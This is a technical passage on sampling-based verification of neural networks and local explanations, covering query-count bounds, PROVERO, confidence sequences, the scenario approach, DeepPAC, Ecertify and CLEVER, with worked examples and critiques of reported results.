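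Randomised models pose another difficulty because they can give different outputs for the same input. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) list, as one limit of earlier verifiers, that they handle only deterministic networks. Baluta, Chua and colleagues instead measure how often a property fails, which makes sense for a randomised model as long as its runs are independent.

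They also gave scale as a reason, but that reason has weakened since 2020. Li and colleagues tested image models with up to 80 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16 has. But these included full-size vision transformers, whereas the image classifiers in the competition's transformer benchmark had fewer than 80,000 parameters. A query takes as much computation as running the model, however many neurons might switch on or off inside the cube.

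Sampling has this generality, but it supports a weaker claim than a proof from the weights. Random queries can support the claim that violations are rare in a region, but without further assumptions they cannot rule out a violation at an untested input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that, for text models, a black-box verifier may need a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs to guarantee a property for all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10^14 inputs of length three.

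SobolBox, a tool in the competition, shows both the appeal and the risk of using only queries. It spreads its inputs evenly and then searches near the most extreme outputs. It was one of the nine tools that answered all 60 LinearizeNN instances correctly, although its "no violation" answers there were not proofs. On a benchmark of image generators, it was penalized for two of its answers.

Someone who has the weights should therefore try a proof first if the network is small or uses standard layers, especially if a single violation could do serious harm or an adversary might search for one. A proof may well be feasible for a lender's network with 23 inputs. It is still worth running a few queries first, because finding a violation would disprove agreement without running the verifier. Sampling is better when the verifier runs out of time or when rare violations are acceptable. For a compiled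 engine that differs from the original only in its rounding, even someone with the weights will usually have to run both versions.

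## Testing one region with random queries

Suppose an analyst draws Q inputs at random from a cube of fixed size around x0, runs both models on each, and finds fidelity of at least θ every time. This result can support a *volume certificate*, a claim that violations make up at most a stated fraction of the cube, but it cannot support a worst-case certificate, however large Q is. With many features, the two claims can differ greatly.

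### The zero-failure rule

The *violating fraction*, v, is the probability that a random input from the cube is a violation. If inputs are drawn uniformly, v is the share of the cube's volume where fidelity falls below θ. The analyst chooses a *tolerated fraction*, v0, and an *error probability*, δ, which is the maximum allowed chance of certifying a cube whose v is above v0.

One random input passes with probability 1 − v, so Q independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − v)^Q. If v is greater than v0, this is less than (1 − v0)^Q. The analyst therefore needs a Q for which

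(1 − v0)^Q ≤ δ, which means Q ≥ log δ / log(1 − v0).

For δ = 0.01 and v0 = 1%, the two logarithms are −4.605 and −0.01005. Their ratio is 458.2, so 459 queries are enough. The same calculation gives these numbers for other choices:

| Tolerated fraction | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

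Raising confidence by cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% little more than doubles the number of queries needed. Cutting v0 by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many. A small sample is weak evidence, even if every query passes. In an example from Li and colleagues, 100 draws all pass 37% of the time when v is 1%.

The formula does not include the number of features or the size of the model. Each query has only two possible results, so the calculation is the same as for a factory that inspects random items from a very large batch. At 99% purity and 99% confidence, a single test takes 459 queries, whether the input is the lender's 23 features or an image with 150,528 numbers. Havasi and colleagues use this rule to test their boxes, but their search may run many tests and gives each one only a share of δ, so the first takes about 500 queries and later ones take more.

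The error probability describes the procedure before the queries are drawn, not the chance that a particular certified cube is bad. If an analyst tests 1,000 cubes and v is just above 1% in all of them, about ten will pass, and all of those certificates will be false.

### A true certificate with a violation inside

A volume certificate can miss violations, as the example with a known answer shows. The explanation is a quarter too flat, and at θ = 0.75 an input is a violation when its features sum to more than 1 or less than −1. With d = 100 features, the true half-width is 0.01. If the analyst tests a cube with twice that half-width, w = 0.02, all 100 features equal 0.02 at the worst corner, so they sum to 2 and fidelity is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

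Random inputs almost never come near that corner. Each feature is uniform between −0.02 and 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115. Because the features are independent, their sum has a standard deviation √100 times as large, about 0.115. A violation requires a sum above 1 or below −1, which is about 8.7 standard deviations from the mean. A standard tail bound for sums of uniform variables shows that the probability is at most 2e^(−37.5), or roughly 10^−16. Even a billion queries would have at most about one chance in ten million of finding a violation.

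The 459 queries will therefore pass. The volume certificate will be true because v is far below 1%, but a worst-case certificate for the same cube would be false. Passing is the expected result here, so drawing a new set of random queries would not help.

The gap between the two certificates grows with the number of features, d. The largest cube without violations has a half-width of w = 1/d. In a cube of half-width w, the sum has a standard deviation of w√(d/3). For large d, v reaches 1% when a sum of 1 is about 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, which happens at w ≈ 0.67/√d.

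| Features | Largest w with no violations | Largest w with v ≤ 0.1% | Largest w with v ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 23 | 0.043 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0053 | 0.0067 |

The volume certificate is a good substitute for the worst-case one when there are two features, but with 100 features it allows a cube almost seven times too wide. Making v0 ten times smaller barely changes that.

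Uniform queries can also miss violations near the centre. A cube with the same centre but half the width takes up only 1/2^d of the volume, which for the lender's 23 features is about one part in 8.4 million. The formula could be wrong for nearly every applicant in that inner cube, who are the most similar to the applicant it was fitted to, and 4,603 uniform queries would still miss the problem more than 99.9% of the time.

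Whether the density of errors matters depends on how inputs arise. Baluta and colleagues justify measuring it with the example of randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common label. If one of two networks has its nearest error further away but more errors overall, its smoothed version can be wrong where the other's is right, so the density of errors is the better guide. An attacker, however, looks for the nearest error. A lender who tells an applicant which features to change is also choosing a direction, and has little reason to expect the result to resemble a random draw.

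### Allowing for some violations

The zero-failure rule rejects many cubes that meet the requirement. If v is 0.5%, half of what the user tolerates, 459 draws include at least one violation 90% of the time, and the cube is rejected. A cube passes half the time when v is about 0.15%. This helps explain why Havasi and colleagues measured purities of around 99.99% in boxes that were only required to reach 99%.

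A test can allow some violations if it makes more queries. The usual tool is the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which gives lower and upper bounds on a probability from the number of failures in a fixed number of draws. The upper bound, U, after k violations in Q queries is the value of v at which k or fewer violations would have probability exactly δ:

Σ C(Q, i) U^i (1 − U)^(Q−i) = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

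Here C(Q, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the Q queries are violations. The cube passes if U is at most v0. With k = 0 only one term remains, (1 − U)^Q = δ, which is the zero-failure rule again. For v0 = 1% and δ = 1%, the costs and benefits are:

| Violations allowed | Queries needed | Chance of passing if v = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 10% |
| 1 | 662 | 16% |
| 2 | 838 | 21% |
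| 5 | 1,307 | 36% |

The analyst has to choose a row before starting. Suppose she plans for 459 queries, sees one violation, and continues to 662, hoping to see no more. Either test alone has at most a 1% chance of wrongly passing a cube whose v is just above 1%. But the cube now has two chances to pass, so the combined error is about 1.6%. If she also allows the third row, the error rises to about 2.0%.

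An analyst using the zero-failure rule can safely stop testing and reject a cube at the first violation, because doing so never produces a certificate.

### PROVERO's interval tests

Baluta and colleagues designed PROVERO, an early query-based verifier for neural networks, to decide whether v is at most v0 or greater than v0 + η, where η is a margin the user chooses. The direct approach is to estimate v to within η/2, which by their calculation takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² queries. For v0 = 10%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%, that is more than 55 million queries. If v is really 30%, far fewer would be enough to decide, so PROVERO runs easier tests first to reduce the number of queries.

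PROVERO instead tests an interval with endpoints a and b. It draws

N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² ln(1/δ) / (b − a)²

inputs and compares the observed share of violations with a cutoff between a and b. A share above the cutoff is evidence that v is greater than a, and a share at or below it is evidence that v is no greater than b. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an observed share is likely to stray from the true probability. Because the squared width is in the denominator, wide intervals are cheap.

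Some of the intervals end at v0, and a low observed share in one of those tests proves that the cube qualifies. Others begin at v0 + η or higher, and a high observed share proves that it does not. In one example from Baluta and colleagues, v0 is 10%, v is 30%, and PROVERO tests the interval from 15% to 25%. At δ = 1% this takes about 870 queries, with a cutoff near 20%. The observed share will almost certainly be above the cutoff, so PROVERO concludes that v is greater than 15% and the cube does not qualify. If a test is inconclusive, PROVERO halves the intervals, moving them closer to v0, and tries again. The last test, on the interval from v0 to v0 + η, would take about 4.6 million queries in this example.

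Every test has some chance of error, so PROVERO calculates the largest number of tests it could run, about 19 here, and gives each an equal share of δ. By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one test errs is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total is at most δ. Tests with smaller shares need more queries. Baluta and colleagues report that, with these shares, reaching an answer takes 4,246 queries when v is 30%.

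On its first interval, from 0 to v0, the formula reduces to 2 ln(1/δ)/v0 and the cutoff is zero. This is the zero-failure rule with about twice as many queries, and PROVERO needs still more because it divides δ.

PROVERO may return either yes or no when v lies between v0 and v0 + η, so a yes supports only the claim that v is at most v0 + η. For example, with v0 = 1% and η = 0.5%, a yes certifies that v is at most 1.5%.

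### Checking the evidence as it arrives

ProCerDCL, the compiler-testing tool of Li and colleagues, replaces the series of intervals with one test that has three possible answers:

- YES means that v is at most v0.
- NO means that v is greater than v0 + η.
- NONE means that the evidence supports neither claim.

A wrong YES and a wrong NO each have probability at most δ. When v lies between v0 and v0 + η, YES and NO both count as errors and NONE is the correct answer, so a YES from this test is a stronger claim than a YES from PROVERO. The guarantee does not limit how often the test returns NONE, and a procedure that always returned NONE would satisfy it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the test gives useful answers. In those experiments, PROVERO needed roughly four times as many queries as this test to search for a robustness radius.

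The test keeps a lower and an upper bound on v and updates them as results arrive. It stops and returns YES when the upper bound falls to v0 or below, or NO when the lower bound rises above v0 + η. If neither happens within a fixed number of queries, it returns NONE. That limit comes from PROVERO's formula for N, applied to the gap from v0 to v0 + η, and is 22,105 queries at the default settings of v0 = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%.

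This stopping rule involves checking the results repeatedly, so ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds would give too many false certificates, as in the example of 459 and then 662 queries. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, show how severe this problem can be. If someone estimates the mean of a normal distribution and keeps adding data, then with probability 1 there will be two sample sizes whose usual confidence intervals do not overlap.

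One correction is to fix the number of checks, T, in advance and allow each check an error probability of δ/T. The union bound then keeps the total error probability at or below δ. This method is simple, but it makes each bound wider as T increases.

The other correction is a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 99% interval contains the true value with probability 99% at one sample size fixed in advance. A 99% confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 99%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, by Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), points out that the analyst may stop by any rule or decide to continue after all. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a series of intervals has this 99% guarantee if and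 only if, for every rule that uses the data to decide when to stop, the interval at the stopping time contains the true value with probability at least 99%.

ProCerDCL uses a construction that goes back to Herbert Robbins in the 1960s and 1970s. Let u be a candidate for the unknown v. After n queries with k violations, the probability of the observed results under u is u^k (1 − u)^(n−k). The construction averages this probability over all candidates, with weights fixed in advance, and divides the average by the probability under u. This ratio starts at 1, and a high value is evidence against u.

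If u is the true value, the ratio has no tendency to grow. Let q be the chance that the weighted average assigns to a violation on the next query. A violation occurs with probability u and multiplies the ratio by q/u. A pass occurs with probability 1 − u and multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − u). The expected multiplier is

u × q/u + (1 − u) × (1 − q)/(1 − u) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The analyst can therefore discard each candidate as soon as its ratio reaches 1/δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, will never discard the true value. Pace and Salvan note that this works for any positive weights. A poor choice of weights only makes the intervals wider.

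ProCerDCL's weights, a Beta(½, ½) distribution, favour values near 0 and 1. If no violations have appeared, the weighted average is close to 1/√(πn), and the test discards u when

(1 − u)^n ≤ δ/√(πn).

The zero-failure rule has δ alone on the right, so the factor √(πn) is the price of checking whenever one likes. These are the fewest queries that can certify v0 = 1% at δ = 1%, with ProCerDCL's default margin and no violations:

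| Test | Queries |
|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule, checked once | 459 |
| Confidence sequence, checked after every query | 851 |
| Corrected Clopper–Pearson, checked every 256 queries | 1,024 |
| Corrected Clopper–Pearson, checked after every query | 1,523 |

The oldest and simplest test needs the fewest queries when a cube has practically no violations. The sequential tests are worth their extra queries when a few violations turn up, because they can continue, or when v is high, because they can stop early with a NO. Howard and colleagues found that, more generally, sequential methods lose a moderate amount of precision. One of their confidence sequences stayed at most twice as wide as ordinary fixed-sample intervals, from small samples to ones 100,000 times larger.

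### What the draws and the model must satisfy

These calculations multiply probabilities across queries, so the draws must be independent and come from the same distribution. For a cube, the analyst can do this easily by drawing each feature separately and uniformly. Repeated or closely related inputs are not independent. If 459 queries consist of 46 inputs and small variations on them, they may provide little more evidence than 46 queries, which would support a v0 of about 10%. Evenly spaced points are not independent draws either, although they may be a sensible way to look for violations.

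The models must also stay fixed during the test, and the result for one input must not depend on earlier queries or on other inputs in the same batch. If a vendor updated its scoring model halfway through, for example, the first 200 results would come from one function and the rest from another.

Li and colleagues checked this condition for compiled models on about 100,000 perturbed inputs. The results did not change when they ran the same batches ten times, changed the order within a batch, or replaced half of a batch with other inputs. Because TensorRT's labels can depend on the batch size, a certificate obtained with batches of 256 applies only to that size.

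If a model is randomised and its runs are independent, the violating fraction accounts for the randomness of both the input and the model, so the same input may pass on one run and fail on the next.

### Fitting and testing on the same queries

The zero-failure rule also assumes that the explanation was fixed before the analyst drew the test inputs. LIME fits its formula to the results of thousands of model queries, so the analyst can't validly reuse those results as the test. In the extreme case, an explanation that memorises 459 answers and returns 0 everywhere else passes all 459 tests on those inputs, but may be wrong on almost the whole cube.

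The simplest remedy is to draw fresh inputs after the fit. The explanation is fixed by then, so v is a single number and 459 new queries are enough, however complicated the fitting was. The same remedy works if the analyst used earlier results to choose the region or the distribution.

When queries are expensive, the *scenario approach* can sometimes justify using the same ones for both purposes. It comes from robust control, where engineers choose a design that must satisfy infinitely many constraints and enforce only a random sample of them. Applied to an explanation, it chooses the weights of the linear formula and a number λ so that

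|g(x) − e(x)| ≤ λ at every sampled input,

with λ as small as possible. If the fit involves m unknown numbers, the theorem says that

Q ≥ (2/v0)(ln(1/δ) + m)

queries are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two models then exceeds λ on at most a fraction v0 of the cube. If λ is no more than 0.25, this is a volume certificate at θ = 0.75.

The number of queries now depends on the number of features, because each feature adds a weight. The lender's formula has 23 weights and an intercept, so including λ makes m = 25. For v0 = 1% and δ = 1%, the theorem requires 5,922 queries, compared with 459 fresh queries after an ordinary fit.

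A sharper version of the bound needs fewer queries. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) gives it in terms of the Beta distribution. Written out, the bound is the same sum as in the Clopper–Pearson bound, with m − 1 in place of k. Fitting m numbers therefore takes as many queries as allowing m − 1 violations. Fitting six numbers takes 1,307 queries, and fitting the lender's 25 takes about 3,800.

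Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) set out the theorem's conditions in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. The constraints must be convex in the unknown numbers, and the problem must have a single solution once a rule breaks any ties. A linear formula fitted by minimising λ meets these conditions, but LIME's fit does not, because it minimises a weighted average of squared errors and can leave large errors at individual samples. Wu and colleagues also warn against using the full δ at several stages of one analysis, which is just as easy a mistake to make when testing several regions.

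### DeepPAC

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the scenario approach to test robustness. Its tool, DeepPAC, fits a linear function to a network's scores inside a cube and then looks for the worst point of that function. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to v0.

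They illustrate it on a small network with two inputs and two classes, in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The quantity of interest is the second class's score minus the first's, which should stay negative. The fit has four unknowns, an intercept, two weights and λ, so v0 = 1% and δ = 0.1% require 2,182 queries. The result is

−22.4 + 2.8x1 − 9.1x2, with λ = 9.8.

A linear function over a cube is largest at a corner, and the signs of the weights determine which one. Here that corner is (1, −1), where the function equals −10.5. Adding λ gives −0.7, which is still negative, so DeepPAC accepts the square.

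For images, the fit can have too many unknowns. With handwritten digits of 784 pixels and ten classes, it had 7,065 variables and ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes. DeepPAC therefore fits each class separately, then draws fresh inputs to find a λ that covers all of them. The weights are fixed by then, so λ is the only unknown and 1,582 fresh queries are enough for the same v0 and δ.

One experiment compared DeepPAC with PROVERO on 12 digit classifiers, using v0 = 1% and δ = 0.1% for both. It also included a white-box verifier, which proves that a radius is safe, and an attack, which shows that a radius is too large by finding an error within it. PROVERO's radius was usually above 100 on a brightness scale of 255 and larger than the radius at which the attack found an error. DeepPAC's radius mostly fell between the verifier's radius and the attack's.

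PROVERO's certificates were still correct, since they allowed 1% of inputs to fail. As in the 100-feature example, an attack finds the networks' errors easily but random sampling almost never does. DeepPAC also gives only a volume certificate for the network, because the network may differ from the linear function by more than λ on a fraction v0 of the cube. Li, Sun and colleagues plot part of the square where this happens in the two-input example. DeepPAC gives more realistic radii because it uses the size of each score as well as whether the label changed, and extends the trend to the corners.

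The same method would find the fault in the cube with 100 features, where the difference between the model and the explanation is exactly 0.25 times the sum of the features. Even though every sample passed, a linear fit to the sampled differences with λ = 0 would recover that function. Its positive weights would point to the corner where all features equal 0.02, and one query there would show a fidelity of 0.5. This works because the error grows steadily towards the corner. The fit would miss a narrow spike in the error between samples.

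## Directing queries towards the lowest fidelity

Queries drawn uniformly from a cube seldom land in the small part of it where fidelity is lowest. *Ecertify*, a procedure by Dhurandhar and colleagues, offers two alternatives to uniform sampling that concentrate queries around selected points. Unlike DeepPAC, which uses a linear fit, it assumes nothing about the shape of the model.

### Three ways to spend the queries

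The simplest strategy, *unif*, draws Q inputs uniformly from the region. The region passes if fidelity is at least θ at every one of these inputs, as under the zero-failure rule.

The second strategy, *unifI* ("uniform incremental"), works in rounds. In each round, it draws some centres uniformly and queries inputs sampled from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around each one. From one round to the next, the number of centres doubles and the number of queries around each one halves, so the sampling gradually covers more places in less detail.

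The third strategy, *adaptI* ("adaptive incremental"), also draws centres uniformly, but several times within a round it drops the less promising half of those that remain. A centre is promising if one of the inputs near it had low fidelity.

With Q = 1,000, there are nine rounds, because log2(1,000) is just under 10 and the algorithm rounds down. Each round gets Q/log2(Q) queries, or about 100:

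| Round | unifI: centres × queries each | adaptI: centres at the start | adaptI: queries per surviving centre, stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 50 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 4 × 25 | 4 | 12, 25 |
| 3 | 8 × 12 | 8 | 4, 8, 16 |
| 4 | 16 × 6 | 16 | 1, 3, 6, 12 |
| 5 | 32 × 3 | 16 | 1, 3, 6, 12 |
| 6 | 64 × 1 | 16 | 1, 3, 6, 12 |
| 7 to 9 | 100 × 1 | 16 | 1, 3, 6, 12 |

In round 4, adaptI queries one input near each of 16 centres. It keeps the eight centres with the worst results and queries three inputs near each, then six near each of the worst four, then twelve near each of the worst two. A centre kept through all four stages receives 22 queries, compared with 6 under unifI. Because of rounding, unifI makes 852 queries in total and adaptI makes 822. Both stop early if they find a violation.

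Dhurandhar and colleagues illustrate the strategies on the example with a known answer, using two features and w = 0.5. In this case, adaptI concentrates its queries near the two bad corners, as intended.

Directing queries towards the lowest fidelity has much less effect with 100 features. The standard deviation of the Gaussians is the width of the region divided by the number of features, which keeps most samples inside the region. In the cube with w = 0.02, that is 0.0002 per feature. The sum of the features, which determines whether an input is a violation, has a standard deviation of about 0.115 across random centres, but typically changes by only 0.002 between a centre and an input sampled near it. Extra queries around a centre therefore nearly repeat its first result. adaptI also only chooses which centres to keep. If it moved each centre to the worst input found nearby, it could get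 closer to the corner. Over the nine rounds it samples in 110 places, while unif samples in 1,000.

### The chance of getting close to the minimum

Let f* be the lowest fidelity in the region and f̂ the lowest that the queries find. f̂ can never be below f*, so a region without violations always passes, and a region with violations passes only if the queries miss all of them. Dhurandhar and colleagues bound the probability that f̂ is within ε of f*.

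For uniform sampling, let F be the share of the region where fidelity is at most f* + ε. As in the zero-failure rule, all Q queries miss that part with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−QF). So

P(f̂ − f* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−QF).

With 1,000 queries and F = 0.005, the bound is 1 − exp(−5), or 99.3%. With F = 0.00001 it is 1 − exp(−0.01), or 1%.

If the lowest fidelity is at least ε below θ, the chance of wrongly passing the region is at most exp(−QF). The zero-failure rule has no such margin. A user who knew F could use the number of queries to support a claim about how bad the worst input is, as well as how common violations are.

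The other two bounds have the same form. Let r be the number of queries per round, n the number of centres at the start of a round, and F′ the share of samples around a given centre with fidelity within ε of f*. The bounds are

unifI: 1 − exp(−(r/n) F′)

adaptI: 1 − exp(−((n − 1) r / (n log2 n)) F′)

where the algorithm rounds the number in front of F′ down, and F′ belongs to the best centre. Each bound uses whichever round gives the highest value.

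With r = 100 and n = 16, unifI multiplies F′ by 6 and adaptI multiplies it by 23. Uniform sampling multiplies F by 1,000, so adaptI's bound is better in such a round only if the low-fidelity share around the best centre is at least 43 times the share in the whole region. That is plausible if a centre lands near the minimum. The adaptI bound also assumes the best centre survives every cut, although a single unlucky sample could eliminate it.

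A pass from unifI or adaptI does not support a volume certificate in the usual way, because inputs around a shared centre are not independent draws from the region. An analyst with 1,000 queries could use 459 for uniform draws, enough for a tolerated fraction of 1% at δ = 1%, and the other 541 for a directed search. The analyst would reject the cube if either set contained a violation. The directed queries can only add rejections, so they cannot make the volume certificate less reliable.

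### Estimating F from the same queries

F is unknown in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution of the sampled fidelities, a technique called kernel density estimation. The fit is quick because the curve is one-dimensional however many features there are. But F describes the extreme low end of the distribution, where there are few samples or none.

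The estimate also needs f*, which is unknown, so they try substituting either f̂, which they describe as somewhat optimistic, or θ, which is conservative if the region really has no violations.

The substitute f̂ can be far too optimistic. In the cube with 100 features and w = 0.02, the true minimum is 0.5, but the lowest of 1,000 uniform queries is typically about 0.90. Roughly 0.23% of the cube has fidelity within 0.01 of that value. With this share, the formula gives 1 − exp(−2.3), or 90% confidence that f̂ is within 0.01 of the minimum, although it is 0.4 too high. The calculation only compares the lowest sampled value with the other sampled values, and the sample misses the corner where the minimum lies.

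With θ as the substitute, the bound should be close to zero here, since no query comes anywhere near 0.75. Dhurandhar and colleagues nevertheless report high values with both substitutes on the same synthetic model. The exact F is easy to work out for the largest cube without violations, where f* = θ = 0.75. With ε = 0.01, as they use, F is the volume cut off at the two worst corners, divided by the volume of the cube:

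| Features | Exact F | Exact bound, Q = 1,000 | Reported bound for unif, using θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 6 × 10^−14 | below 10^−10 | 1.000 |
| 100 | below 10^−127 | practically 0 | 1.000 |

At Q = 100, the reported bound using the true f* is almost the same with 1 feature (0.457) as with 10,000 (0.449), although the exact share falls sharply. The paper's appendix does not explain the discrepancy. These estimates should not count as evidence that a region with many features is free of violations.

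*Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) shows the same danger on a smaller scale. It estimates how often a soil slope with 200 random inputs fails. A curve fitted to an ordinary random sample gave a failure probability of 0.0024, but sampling concentrated on the failures gave 0.00091. Overestimating failure is cautious in engineering but dangerous for Ecertify's bound, because a larger F means more confidence. With 1,000 queries, replacing 0.00091 by 0.0024 would raise the bound from 60% to 91%.

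### Using the two lowest fidelities

Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest observations, offers a bound that does not need F. It assumes that, very close to the minimum, the share of the region within ε of f* grows as a power of ε:

F ≈ η ε^κ.

Let f1 and f2 be the lowest and second-lowest fidelities among Q independent queries. Once f2 is known, f1 is a random draw from the part of the region where fidelity is below f2. The share of the region below f1, divided by the share below f2, is therefore equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The constant η cancels in this ratio, which leaves

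((f1 − f*) / (f2 − f*))^κ

uniform between 0 and 1. It follows that (f1 − f*)/(f2 − f*) is at most some number t with probability t^κ. If f1 is exactly ε above the minimum, the fraction equals ε/(ε + f2 − f1). Using that value for t gives

confidence that f1 − f* ≤ ε = (1 + (f2 − f1)/ε)^(−κ).

A wide gap between the two lowest fidelities suggests the minimum could be much lower still. Suppose there are two features, f1 = 0.80 and f2 = 0.81, and ε = 0.05. The confidence is 1/1.2, or 83%, if κ = 1, and 69% if κ = 2.

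The exponent κ depends on the shape of the minimum. Near a smooth minimum inside the region, fidelity rises with the square of the distance from it, so inputs whose fidelity is within ε of f* lie within a distance proportional to √ε. In d dimensions their volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so κ = d/2. Dhurandhar and colleagues use this value, following a 1981 result by L. de Haan.

The exponent κ = d/2 does not suit their synthetic example, where fidelity rises linearly with distance from a corner. The distance is therefore proportional to ε, the volume to ε^d, and κ = d. Doubling the exponent squares the confidence. For 10 features and 10,000 queries, they report 32% for uniform sampling and 65% for a version of unifI with independent draws. With κ = d, these become 10% and 42%. If some features are at the edge of the region and the rest at a smooth interior minimum, κ lies between d/2 and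 d.

This method is less likely to give false assurance than the estimate of F. In the 100-feature cube with w = 0.02, the gap between the two lowest fidelities among 1,000 uniform queries averages about 0.008. With ε = 0.01, the confidence is practically zero even at κ = d/2. For 90% confidence, ε would have to be about 3.8, many times the distance between f1 and the true minimum. The formula correctly gives no assurance here, but it would also give little or none for many cubes with no violations. It is also exact only as Q approaches infinity, and 1,000 queries in 100 dimensions don't get close to the corner where the power law holds.

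### CLEVER and its critics

Extreme value theory was used earlier in robustness testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score for how far an input can move before a network changes its label.

CLEVER starts from the margin between the predicted class's score and another class's score. If the margin at x0 is 2 and it can shrink by at most 4 per unit of distance, the other class cannot overtake within a distance of 0.5. The steepest slope is hard to find, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling. It draws batches of random inputs around x0, computes the slope at each one from the network's gradients, and records the largest slope in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima and uses that upper end as its estimate. The score is the margin divided by this slope, up to a maximum radius that the user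 sets.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes CLEVER's result as an estimated lower bound on the smallest change that would alter the label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that CLEVER overestimates the safe distance under gradient masking, where a network's gradients give no useful information about nearby label changes.

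The simplest case is a staircase function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Random inputs practically never land exactly on a jump, so every sampled slope is zero. The estimated safe distance is then as large as the settings allow, even if the label changes at the next step.

A reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), points out that CLEVER uses the scores before they are converted to probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. It also argues that CLEVER is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients because it samples many perturbed images, but it accepts that staircase-like layers need separate treatment. These points answer some examples of masking but not the general objection, because sampling can still miss a narrow region where the slope is much steeper.

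Ecertify avoids the staircase problem by comparing outputs instead of slopes. It also needs no gradients, unlike CLEVER, which is therefore not a black-box method. But f̂ is an estimated minimum, just as CLEVER's slope is an estimated maximum, so Goodfellow's objection applies to f̂ too.

### The synthetic experiment

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the three strategies on the piecewise linear example, where the true half-width is 1/d. They varied the number of features from 1 to 10,000 and Q from 10 to 10,000, checked up to ten regions per search, and averaged the results over ten runs.

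For comparison, they adapted a toolbox for *zeroth-order optimisation*, which looks for a function's minimum using only its values. One simple version changes a feature and keeps the change if fidelity falls. In the 100-feature cube, moving each feature in turn to the face that lowers fidelity would reach a worst corner in a few hundred queries. This kind of search is good at finding violations, but finding none does not show that they are rare.

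These are the average half-widths at Q = 10,000, with running times in seconds:

| Features | True w | unif | unifI | adaptI | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.4) | 0.117 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.6) | 0.1 (15) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 (0.6) | 0.01 (1.7) | 0.01 (0.5) | 0.009 (56) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 (0.6) | 0.001 (14) | 0.0009 (5) | 0.001 (289) |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 (5) | 0.000091 (113) | 0.000094 (88) | 0.000093 (4,385) |

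All four methods ended close to the truth. Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that unif suffices up to about 100 features, unifI is preferable around 1,000, and adaptI is best around 10,000. The synthetic model takes almost no time to run, so the times mostly measure each method's overhead. The gap in times would narrow if each query required running a large network.

The results reported for uniform queries are better than uniform sampling should produce. With 100 features, random queries practically never find a violation in a cube of half-width 0.02. About half the time, 10,000 uniform queries would find no violation in a cube of half-width 0.043, and ten would find none in a cube of half-width 0.09. The search should therefore return half-widths several times too large, yet the reported average is 0.01 with 10,000 queries and 0.012 with ten.

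The likely reason is a rule in the outer search, which decides which cube to test next. When a cube fails, Ecertify measures how far each feature of the worst input it found is from x0. The smallest of those distances above the half-width already certified becomes the upper limit for all later cubes. This limit is a cautious guess, because the violation rules out only cubes that contain the input, which are those with a half-width of at least the largest distance.

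Suppose the first cube has a half-width of 1. With 100 features it almost certainly fails, and the smallest of 100 random distances between 0 and 1 averages 1/101, or 0.0099. Every later cube is narrower than that smallest distance and passes easily, so the search converges to it. The search therefore returns about 0.01 whatever Q is, which is close to the true answer of 1/d only by coincidence.

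Other details fit this explanation. The smallest distance varies a lot from run to run, and averaging ten runs should leave a standard error of about 0.003, compared with reported errors of 0.003 to 0.005 for uniform sampling. In the appendix, Dhurandhar and colleagues also try setting the limit to the mean or the largest distance, and both choices overestimate the half-width when there are many features. They do not explain the accuracy of their results this way, and the paper does not state the size of the first cube, but a starting half-width of 1 appears in the example code for credit data that swag2198 (2024) published in *updates to notebook*.

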